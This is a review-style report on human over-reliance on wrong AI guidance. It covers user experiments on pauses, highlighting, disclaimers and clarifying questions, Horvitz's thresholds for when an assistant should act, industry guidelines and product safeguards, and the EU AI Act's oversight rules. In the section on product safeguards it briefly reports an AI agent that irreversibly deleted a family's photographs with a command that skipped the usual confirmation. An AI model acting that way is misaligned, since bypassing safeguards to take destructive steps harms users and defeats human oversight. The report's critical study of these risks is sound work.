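Over-reliance fell by 16 points with forced thinking. The paper doesn't report under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, but its other figures imply a rough estimate. When the AI was right, people would have chosen correctly on about 72% of questions if they saw its advice at once, and on about 67% with forced thinking. Under-reliance therefore rose by about five points, though the difference may be due to chance. At these rates, forced thinking leaves overall accuracy about the same when the assistant is right about three-quarters of the time, as this one was.

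Forced thinking helped less with the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. Over-reliance on that task fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. People given wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI.

The evidence that users disliked the forced pauses is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On average, people found these designs more complex, but their trust in them and desire to use them were not significantly lower. The evidence of a trade-off is mainly correlational. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do better with designs they liked less and trusted less.

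People who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gained the most. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct swaps rose from 2% to 11%. The share for everyone else rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Only those who enjoy mental effort clearly disliked the forced pauses. Both groups gained about equally on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove.

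In this experiment, the pause gave people time to use what they already knew. The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient in the photograph, and most adults can recognise rice and guess that it is high in carbohydrate. A beginner who waits 30 seconds before reading "sort that column alone" has no comparable knowledge to use during the wait.

A more pointed question might help by giving the user something to consider. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this on plans, the lists of steps that an agent proposes before it starts work. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error in the plan, such as a missing step. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in a step of their choice. Another had to pick the most critical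 step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions over-relied least, and those who considered a failed step over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any groups. So the main comparison does not show that either question is better than a "Proceed" button, although it suggests that a badly chosen question could be worse than a well-chosen one. Participants, however, rated the question about a failed step as more helpful.

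A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict even this. In it, the group asked the assumptions question gave less accurate feedback than the control group (p = 0.002). But the order of all four groups is also the reverse of that in the raw figures, and people did better on the tasks with errors, not worse. Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped the codes for right and wrong in this analysis, in which case it would be evidence for the assumptions question. Until someone checks, the trial is a weak basis for adding questions to an agent's plans.

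### Colouring the doubtful figures

A forced pause delays the user whether the advice is good or bad. Marking only the doubtful parts should be more efficient, because the user can see which parts to check.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) first measured the problem. The researchers asked 90 people to choose one car from each of several pairs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some people used ordinary web search, and the others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long.

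For the Toyota 4Runner in the fifth pair, the AI tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up, but the task required the space with the seats folded down. Accuracy was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the AI tool. All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the tool acted on it, and none asked again about either car. All 24 who got a right answer chose correctly. Over-reliance was therefore 100% and under-reliance was zero. Afterwards, people rated the AI tool as no less reliable than ordinary search.

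Many people who got the right answer had reworded the question or split it into smaller ones. Most people who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's central question.

In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on GPT-3. Some saw its measurements coloured according to the probability the model had assigned to each number as it wrote it. One version marked numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, and another also marked the rest in green.

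| | No colour | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly on the pair where the AI tended to be wrong | 26% | 53% | 58% |

Colour more than doubled accuracy on the difficult pair and did not measurably reduce it on the two easy ones, but it slowed some people down. Among those who saw coloured answers and asked for the whole comparison at once, five of 24 checked further on an easy pair, where the answer was right, compared with 15 of 31 on the difficult pair. Almost nobody who saw the answers without colour checked either one.

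This is the best result of any remedy tested against a control group here, but the set-up favoured it. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair. The model's uncertainty was therefore high when it was likely to be wrong, and anyone who asked again got good information. An assistant working from an outdated help page would not show that uncertainty, and asking it again would not produce better information.

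### Which words to mark

A number's uncertainty is easy to mark with colour because the number is either right or wrong. In longer answers, a low probability is often unrelated to error. For example, when a model names a new variable in a program, it can choose from many equally good names, so each one has a low probability.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of choosing which code to highlight. Thirty programmers at a technology company corrected three short Python programs written by Codex. One version of the editor highlighted code that Codex had given a low probability. Another highlighted code that people were likely to edit, judging by other programmers' earlier corrections of the same programs. Both versions highlighted about the same amount of code.

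| | No highlights | Improbable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time, with a ten-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly faster when the likely edits were highlighted than when the improbable code was, and they found those highlights more useful. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The paper counts the edits people made but doesn't sort them into needed and needless ones, so it doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

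Highlighting likely edits also changed how people treated the unmarked code. They kept 87% of it, compared with 79% of all the code when nothing was marked. That is sensible if the unmarked code is sound. In one program, though, the only highlight was on a stray zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass all the supplied tests but left a fault in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the faulty program, and did so faster than people who made the same mistake without the highlight. About as many people made the mistake in the other versions, so the highlight may have sped up the error without causing it.

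This editor also had an advantage over a product because the researchers had watched people correct these exact programs. An assistant would have to predict corrections to new text.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The probability a model assigns to a word measures how well the word fits the preceding text and the patterns the model has learned, so a false instruction can get a high probability. In one of the Python programs, Codex used the word "end" in a way that Python doesn't allow, and the highlights for improbable code missed it. Similarly, if a model has learned that one sorts a list by selecting a column, it will give "select only that column" a high probability, and the phrase won't be highlighted in red.

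Retrieved documentation can make a model's word probabilities a less reliable sign of whether its guidance is correct. A model that copies a menu path from a help page for an older version of the software may assign every word a high probability because the page is in its input. The probabilities reflect how faithfully the model copied the page, but the page is wrong for this user.

Marking uncertain steps can do harm, because a missing mark suggests that a step is safe. Suppose a user follows 14 of 20 wrong steps before the assistant starts marking the ones it is unsure of. If it then marks ten of the wrong steps, she follows only four of those, but she assumes the other ten are safe and follows nine. Her total falls only from 14 to 13. If the assistant is confident about all 20 wrong steps and so marks none, she follows 18, four more than without the marks.

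Hedged wording and pauses have the same weakness when they depend on the model's confidence. A stricter threshold helps only if the model tends to assign lower probabilities to wrong steps than to right ones. Otherwise the assistant marks more right steps as uncertain along with the wrong ones, and under-reliance rises.

Predicting what people will edit partly avoids the problem, because it uses evidence from outside the model. If many users have corrected a confident but false menu path, the assistant can mark it. But users correct only the errors they notice, so the one-column sort would stay unmarked.

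### A disclaimer, marked words and a withheld answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies side by side with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. One group saw it unchanged and the others saw it with one of these remedies:

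- A disclaimer under every answer reminded people to verify the information.
- Highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability, in pink or red.
- An implicit answer argued for a conclusion without stating it, so people had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The rates below come from the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
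|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words marked | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

Marked words and implicit answers both reduced over-reliance significantly. Under-reliance seems to have risen by 14 points with marked words and eight with implicit answers, though either rise could be due to chance. If the figures are right, marked words prevent as many mistakes as they cause when the assistant is right 56% of the time, and implicit answers do so at 70%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, following a wrong step would have to be about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a right one for marked words to be worthwhile.

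The trade-off was clearer in the bean-jar task. For the implicit answer, the researchers removed the final calculation, and many people didn't bother to do it themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, over-reliance fell from 85% to 57%, but under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%. Both changes were significant. People used both good and bad advice less because it had become too much work.

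Only the disclaimer seemed to make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues divide the first rate by the second, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). With three remedies and two kinds of task, one result of that size could easily be luck. The disclaimer was the same under right and wrong answers, so it could help only by making people read more carefully, and they may stop noticing it after the first few answers.

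Someone with a higher ratio can still make fewer correct decisions. A person who follows 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2.0, while a person who follows 90% and 50% has a ratio of 1.8. But with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the second person makes 88 correct decisions in 100 and the first makes fewer than 24.

Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view of general warnings, which had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment they cover, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. An assistant inside an app could, for example, warn that it often confuses the Mac and Windows menus, so that users know what to check.

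### Feeling surer after a poor decision

Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people handled the advice wrongly than when they handled it well. Of the four groups, only the group that saw marked words showed this effect clearly on its own.

The experiment does not establish why, but its design suggests some reasons. Wrong advice came with a fluent argument, so people who accepted it had what felt like a reason for their answer. Those who rejected correct advice had just reviewed their own reasoning and may have found it more convincing the second time. Participants did not learn which answers were correct. When a few words were in red, people may also have thought the rest of the text had been checked and found correct.

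The disclaimer did better here, since people who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. Marked words led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful overall, but did not make them better at choosing which parts to believe.

### Asking the user questions first

An assistant can also try to prevent mistakes by asking what the user wants. If it asks whether the names should move with the amounts, the beginner's list stays intact. But these questions may affect how closely she reads the answer.

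*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which 180 people asked an assistant to plan everyday purchases and outings. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person got one sound plan and two that broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

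| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more accepting of all plans, the opposite of what a forced pause does. Zheng and colleagues decline to call this a rise in over-reliance and a fall in under-reliance, because people could ask for changes just to suit their taste. People also have less reason to change a plan that fits their stated preferences. But taste can't explain why they accepted more plans that broke a requirement, since the requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

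People more often missed a flaw in a part of the plan they had been asked about, accepting 60% of plans with such a flaw and 43% of plans with a flaw elsewhere. They seem to have assumed the assistant had dealt with the installation because they had told it how they wanted the lock installed.

Clarifying questions can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough errors. Without questions, if 20 plans in 100 are flawed, people accept about eight of the flawed ones. With questions, they accept about eight when only 15 are flawed. The questions therefore have to prevent about a quarter of the flaws just to keep the number of accepted flawed plans from rising. The trial could not measure how many flaws the questions prevent, because the researchers fixed the number in advance.

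### Teaching the missing fact

Most remedies depend on knowledge that newcomers lack. Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that knowledge in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*. Their system, SENSEI, compares a person's actions with an expert's, infers which fact the person has misunderstood, and explains it. For the customer list, it might explain that sorting one column leaves the others where they are. The beginner could then catch the same mistake in later lists, whichever assistant she was using.

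Researchers had twenty people play a cooking game but withheld two facts from each, such as how to open a locked door. The players then read SENSEI's tips and played again. SENSEI identified about 90% of the missing facts. The paper describes these as corrected, but it defines the figure as the share accurately diagnosed, which doesn't measure what the players learned. After reading the tips, they played more like an expert, with the overlap rising from 0.74 to 0.84.

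No group played twice without tips, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The system gave an average of 1.9 helpful tips and 1.6 unnecessary ones per session, but players still rated it 4.3 out of 5. An unnecessary tip about a door is a small nuisance in a game, but a bookkeeper who repeatedly gets explanations of things she knows may stop reading them.

The trial did not measure over-reliance, because SENSEI drew its tips from a correct description of the game. An in-interface assistant would need an equally reliable description of the program, and with one it would make fewer mistakes in the first place.

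### Few trials inside real software

Few trials have tested remedies inside the programs people use every day, and the direct studies of organisations' assistants that Blanchard and colleagues looked for are also scarce. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer. The 2026 trials used essays, travel plans and a game, but still in tools the researchers had built. The programmers correcting Codex's code came closest to ordinary software work, but they too used a special editor.

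*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tests whether telling people what values an AI may have makes them rely on it less when writing. Lower reliance is an improvement only if people reject more bad suggestions than good ones, and with an essay it is often unclear which suggestions were good. Software steps are easier to judge because a researcher can check, for example, whether the right rows in a table moved.

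The trials were also short. People in the experiment by Bo and colleagues typically finished in under ten minutes and saw four pieces of advice. An office worker might see a warning 40 times a day, nearly always above a correct step. She would have good reason to start ignoring it, so it would not help her when a step was wrong.

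## Design rules, safeguards in products and law

Microsoft was studying the effects of wrong guidance decades before these trials. In 1993 it began Lumière, a research project that tried to infer what help people needed from their actions in Excel.

### From Lumière to the Office Assistant

*The Lumière Project* (1998) describes how Horvitz, Breese and colleagues first had human experts play the part of the assistant. Participants worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The experts did not know what the tasks were, and the participants thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

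Experts were often unsure what a participant was trying to do. When an expert guessed wrong, the participant often took the advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The expert took this as a sign that the guess was right and gave more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts learned to hold back, break advice into small steps, and begin with "if you are trying to do x".

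Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for this, but the same loop could occur with a current assistant that monitors the screen. When the assistant suggests the wrong menu and a user opens it, her action also gives the assistant evidence that she wanted that menu.

The Excel prototype looked for signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus or a sudden pause. It estimated how likely the user was to have each of about 40 problems, and how likely she was to welcome help. If the second estimate passed a threshold she had set, a small window offered advice. The window closed with a brief apology if she ignored it, and it included a "volume control" to adjust how often she was interrupted.

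Microsoft based the Office Assistant, an animated character released in Office 97, on the prototype. The assistant covered thousands of possible goals, but it considered only the user's most recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. Microsoft also left out the calculation of when to interrupt, which was designed to limit unwanted advice. According to Horvitz's *Lumiere Project*, a history of the work, the Office team used fairly simple rules to bring up unprompted tips, and the researchers worried that these would distract people.

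### A rule for when to act

Horvitz explained the reasoning behind such thresholds in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read an email, estimated whether the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

The assistant can act (A) or not act (¬A), and the user may have the goal in question (G) or not (¬G). Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user:

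- u(A, G): the assistant acts and the user wanted it to.
- u(¬A, G): the assistant does nothing, although the user wanted help.
- u(A, ¬G): the assistant acts and the user did not want it to.
- u(¬A, ¬G): the assistant rightly does nothing.

If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)
- Not acting: p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

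The assistant should act when the first is larger. To find the threshold, *p\**, let B be the benefit of a wanted action, u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), and let C be the cost of an unwanted one, u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). The two expected utilities are equal when p\* × B = (1 − p\*) × C, which gives

p\* = C / (B + C).

A costlier mistake makes C larger and so raises the threshold.

Suppose an assistant suspects that a user wants to get rid of some old rows in a spreadsheet. Doing this for her when she wants it scores 1, and leaving her to do it by hand scores 0.5, so B is 0.5. Leaving the rows alone when she wants to keep them scores 1. Acting when she wants to keep them scores 0.75 if the assistant only hides the rows, which is a nuisance, and 0 if it deletes them permanently.

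Horvitz adds a third option, asking the user. If asking scores 0.9 whether or not she has the goal, there are two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting without asking.

| | Hide the rows | Delete the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an unwanted action (C) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Act above this probability, if asking is impossible | 33% | 67% |
| Ask between these probabilities | 20% and 60% | 20% and 90% |
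| Act without asking above this probability | 60% | 90% |

The thresholds also depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is more disruptive then, and falls when she is in a hurry, because doing nothing does her more harm. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds.

The rule depends on how accurate the estimate of *p* is, and in Horvitz's version *p* concerns what the user wants. An assistant can assign a 99% probability to the beginner wanting her customers in order of debt and still sort only one column. To catch that mistake, it would need the probability that this particular sort does what she wants. If the model is wrong about how sorting works, it will overestimate that probability and go ahead with the sort.

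LookOut had other protections against bad guesses. It showed users the appointment so they could edit it before saving, and if it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant part of the calendar. Horvitz studied how long people liked to read a message before the program offered help, but he did not test whether they made fewer mistakes when using the program.

### Published design rules

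Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research to 18 guidelines. Eight of them correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. Six of the 18 bear directly on wrong guidance, and the right-hand column lists ways an in-interface assistant could follow them.

| Guideline | Possible use in an in-interface assistant |
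|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | List the programs and versions it covers |
| 2. Make clear how well it can do it | Warn that it often confuses Mac and Windows menus |
| 8. Make it easy to dismiss | Let the user remove a highlight with one key |
| 9. Make it easy to correct | Let her change the selected columns before a sort runs |
| 10. Do less, or ask, when in doubt | Ask whether the names should move with the amounts |
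| 11. Make clear why it did what it did | Show which help page it used |

Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples and violations of the guidelines in 20 popular products. The study tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, not whether people make fewer mistakes with products that follow them. Guidelines 8 and 9 help only users who already suspect that something is wrong.

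An earlier draft had separate guidelines on telling users when to take control and on handing over to a human where appropriate. The team found few products that did either, and merged both into guideline 10. This shortened the list, but the rarity of these features could equally have been a reason to draw designers' attention to them. Newcomers who can't judge whether an instruction is right get more help from a person who can than from an easy way to edit the instruction.

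Apple and Google have also published their own rules. Apple tells designers never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020). Apple also asks them to weigh a feature's benefits against the effort of correcting it. Google's rules include automatically detecting and displaying errors, which would help with silent errors if the software could recognise them.

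Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* deals with wrong output more directly. A product team first estimates how often the AI will be wrong, how hard its mistakes are to notice, and what harm they could do. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would follow. The framework lists unfamiliarity with the task and lack of subject expertise among the factors that increase the risk, and notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect.

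The team then works towards three goals: giving users a realistic idea of what the AI gets wrong, signalling when to check its output, and making those checks easier. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from obstacles people faced in several studies.

Microsoft describes over-reliance as an unsolved problem and warns that many remedies for it can backfire. For example, people may trust an answer more simply because it comes with sources. Teams therefore have to test each remedy with users, including newcomers who may not know enough to spot a mistake. The framework assumes that the AI draws on a reliable source, so it offers less help with an assistant that reads an outdated help page.

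### Safeguards in current products

Makers have put some of these rules into practice. The table shows which errors each kind of safeguard could expose if the user pays attention to it.

| Safeguard | Invented control | Wrong control | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Only by prompting a check | Only by prompting a check | Only by prompting a check |
| Link to a source | Yes, if it covers the right version | Yes, if it covers the user's situation | Yes, if it covers the point |
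| Preview of the result | No, because there is no result | Yes, if she can recognise a bad result | Yes, if the preview contradicts it |
| Undo | No | No, but it can repair the damage | No |
| Confirmation before a permanent step | No | Yes, if the message describes the real effect | Yes, if the message contradicts it |
| Advice to check particular outputs | No | Yes, if she can make the check | Yes, if she can make the check |

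Disclaimers are the most visible safeguard. Copilot in PowerPoint shows new users a list of intended uses, a warning that it can make mistakes, and a reminder to verify the results. Microsoft presents these as applications of guidelines 1 and 2. Copilot Chat, the company's workplace chatbot, keeps a disclaimer on the screen. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that from December they could put the disclaimer in bold and add a link to their organisation's AI policy.

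A link to an employer's policy could be more useful than a general reminder in bold text. General reminders had weak and mixed effects in trials, but an employer knows which version of each program its staff use and could list mistakes that colleagues have already found. Few people are likely to open a policy document in the middle of a task, though, so warnings about the most important mistakes would have to appear beside the assistant's instructions.

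In October 2026, Microsoft added citations to Copilot in Word. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft gave Copilot in Word something AI desperately needs*, welcomed them as a way to check where an answer came from. Citations work well for factual statements in a document, where checking the source may be enough to tell whether the statement is correct. They are less useful for confirming software instructions, because a help page cannot show what the user has selected.

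When an agent does the work itself, the user needs to see what it has done. Windows Central's *Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Visual Studio to reduce AI coding mistakes* reports that, since November 2026, Copilot in the programming tool Visual Studio has shown the results of its actions instead of just listing the steps it attempted. When it hands work to a second agent, a card lists each step as it happens, and the programmer can type a new instruction mid-task.

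Microsoft tested the old and new versions on 157 coding tasks. Using the same AI models, the new version completed 124 and the old one 103. This is an improvement in the agent, but not evidence that programmers catch more errors with the cards. The new version still failed or did not finish at least 33 tasks, and someone has to identify them.

A list of steps that appears as they happen is also different from a preview. The list lets the user stop an agent partway through a long job, but a deleted file is already gone when its step appears. A preview of the result would let the beginner compare Abbott's balance in the sorted customer list with the original before the program changed anything. A preview of only the planned command, "Sort column B", would look correct, so she could still miss the error.

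Undo leaves all the detection to the user, and it covers only what the program can reverse.

Horvitz's rule favours asking before a permanent step unless the assistant is almost certain, because a mistake would do so much harm. If the model writes the confirmation message, it may repeat its own misunderstanding, as in "Delete the empty folder?" The program or operating system can count the files independently and show that the folder holds thousands of photographs. But this check protects people only if the agent can't bypass it. Davidov's agent deleted his family's photographs with a command that skipped the usual safeguard.

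Copilot Vision avoids part of the problem by highlighting the button and leaving the user to click it. This gives her a last chance to read the label and any warning from the program, but the safeguard doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the label.

### Advertising and small print

Some makers also tell people what not to use an assistant for. Microsoft's terms of use for the consumer version of Copilot, dated October 2025, said "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reports that Microsoft dismissed the wording as outdated after it attracted attention online. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that the company also confirmed it needed to update the terms. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment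 Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* points out that the terms for business customers were different.

Warnings of this kind are common. TechSpot notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also tells users that its systems may hallucinate. But these warnings are of little use to someone who needs help with a program. Hardly anyone reads the terms before asking how to sort a list, and the question doesn't seem like a request for important advice, even though a wrong answer can lead someone to send out the wrong invoices.

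Microsoft gives more practical advice in its documentation for Excel and Power BI, its data-reporting program. It tells users to check Copilot's formulas and summaries against the source data and their own business rules, and not to trust confident wording, according to Collab365's *Microsoft says Copilot answers in Excel and Power BI can be wrong*. This check would expose the scrambled customer list if the beginner had read the advice and kept a copy of the original.

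Microsoft's marketing gives a different impression. The company promised on its blog that highlights would eliminate guesswork, and its deleted advertisement showed Copilot recommending a value that was already selected. A few months before that advertisement, the National Advertising Division, an American body within the non-profit BBB National Programs, had examined some of Microsoft's other claims. The division reviews advertisements and recommends changes, which companies can choose to follow.

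BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) summarises the decision on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces:

| Microsoft's claim | The division's finding |
|---|---|
| Copilot can summarise files and draft new content from them | Supported; its undisclosed limits did not affect how people used it |
| Copilot works "seamlessly" across all the user's data, and Business Chat, a Copilot chat tool, helps "in the flow of work" | Microsoft should clearly disclose important limits on how Business Chat helps |
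| 67% to 75% of users say they are more productive, depending on how long they have used it | Microsoft should drop the claim or disclose its basis |

The division's second finding was that people would not necessarily understand the differences between Business Chat and the assistants in individual Office programs, since Microsoft called them all Copilot. Business Chat could not create a document in another Office program, so users had to carry out some steps by hand to get the same result as with Copilot in that program. The same confusion can lead users to accept bad advice. Peasel followed one Copilot's advice on how to recover a feature of a different Copilot, and paid $99 for an upgrade he didn't need.

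The division objected that Microsoft had based a claim about people's actual productivity on a measure of how productive they felt. People can misjudge their own productivity, as participants in several of the user experiments misjudged the accuracy of the advice. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations. The published summary does not address how often Copilot gives wrong instructions, so the finding that some claims were "supported" is not evidence that its guidance is reliable.

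### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike design guidelines, and mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system's provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what it produces.

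Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of automation bias but not its prevention. A provider could arguably meet this part of the article with warnings and training materials even if people kept accepting wrong output.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in who is responsible under the EU AI Act. The provider must enable awareness of over-reliance, but over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary skills, yet workload and office routines can also make people accept output without checking it. Enforcement is difficult too, because proving that someone relied too much on the AI usually means showing what the right decision would have been. Laux and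 Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

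A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product that must undergo an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have a listed use in a sensitive area, such as education, employment, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the European market would be high-risk. As Laux and Ruschemeier note, a design that encourages over-reliance does not make a system high-risk.

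Most office assistants fit neither route. Showing someone how to sort a list or add a footer is not a listed use, and a spreadsheet is not a product that needs a safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that an AI system used solely for aspects of "user assistance" that do not concern safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

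Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers an assistant depends more on what it is used for than on the form its help takes. A side panel that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that shows a recruiter where to find the print button would not. An assistant that guides an operator through the controls of dangerous machinery could also be covered, because a wrong instruction might injure someone. A wrong instruction that scrambles a customer list may cost a business money, but it would not bring the assistant under Article 14.

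The amendment also postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements for listed uses, originally due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those for safety components of regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. So as of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet, even for a high-risk system.

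A weaker duty does apply to ordinary office assistants. Article 4 of the Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the amendment, they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An employer that gives its staff Copilot might do this with a short course that includes examples of wrong instructions. The duty covers staff and others who use the system on the organisation's behalf, so it does not help someone using an assistant at home.
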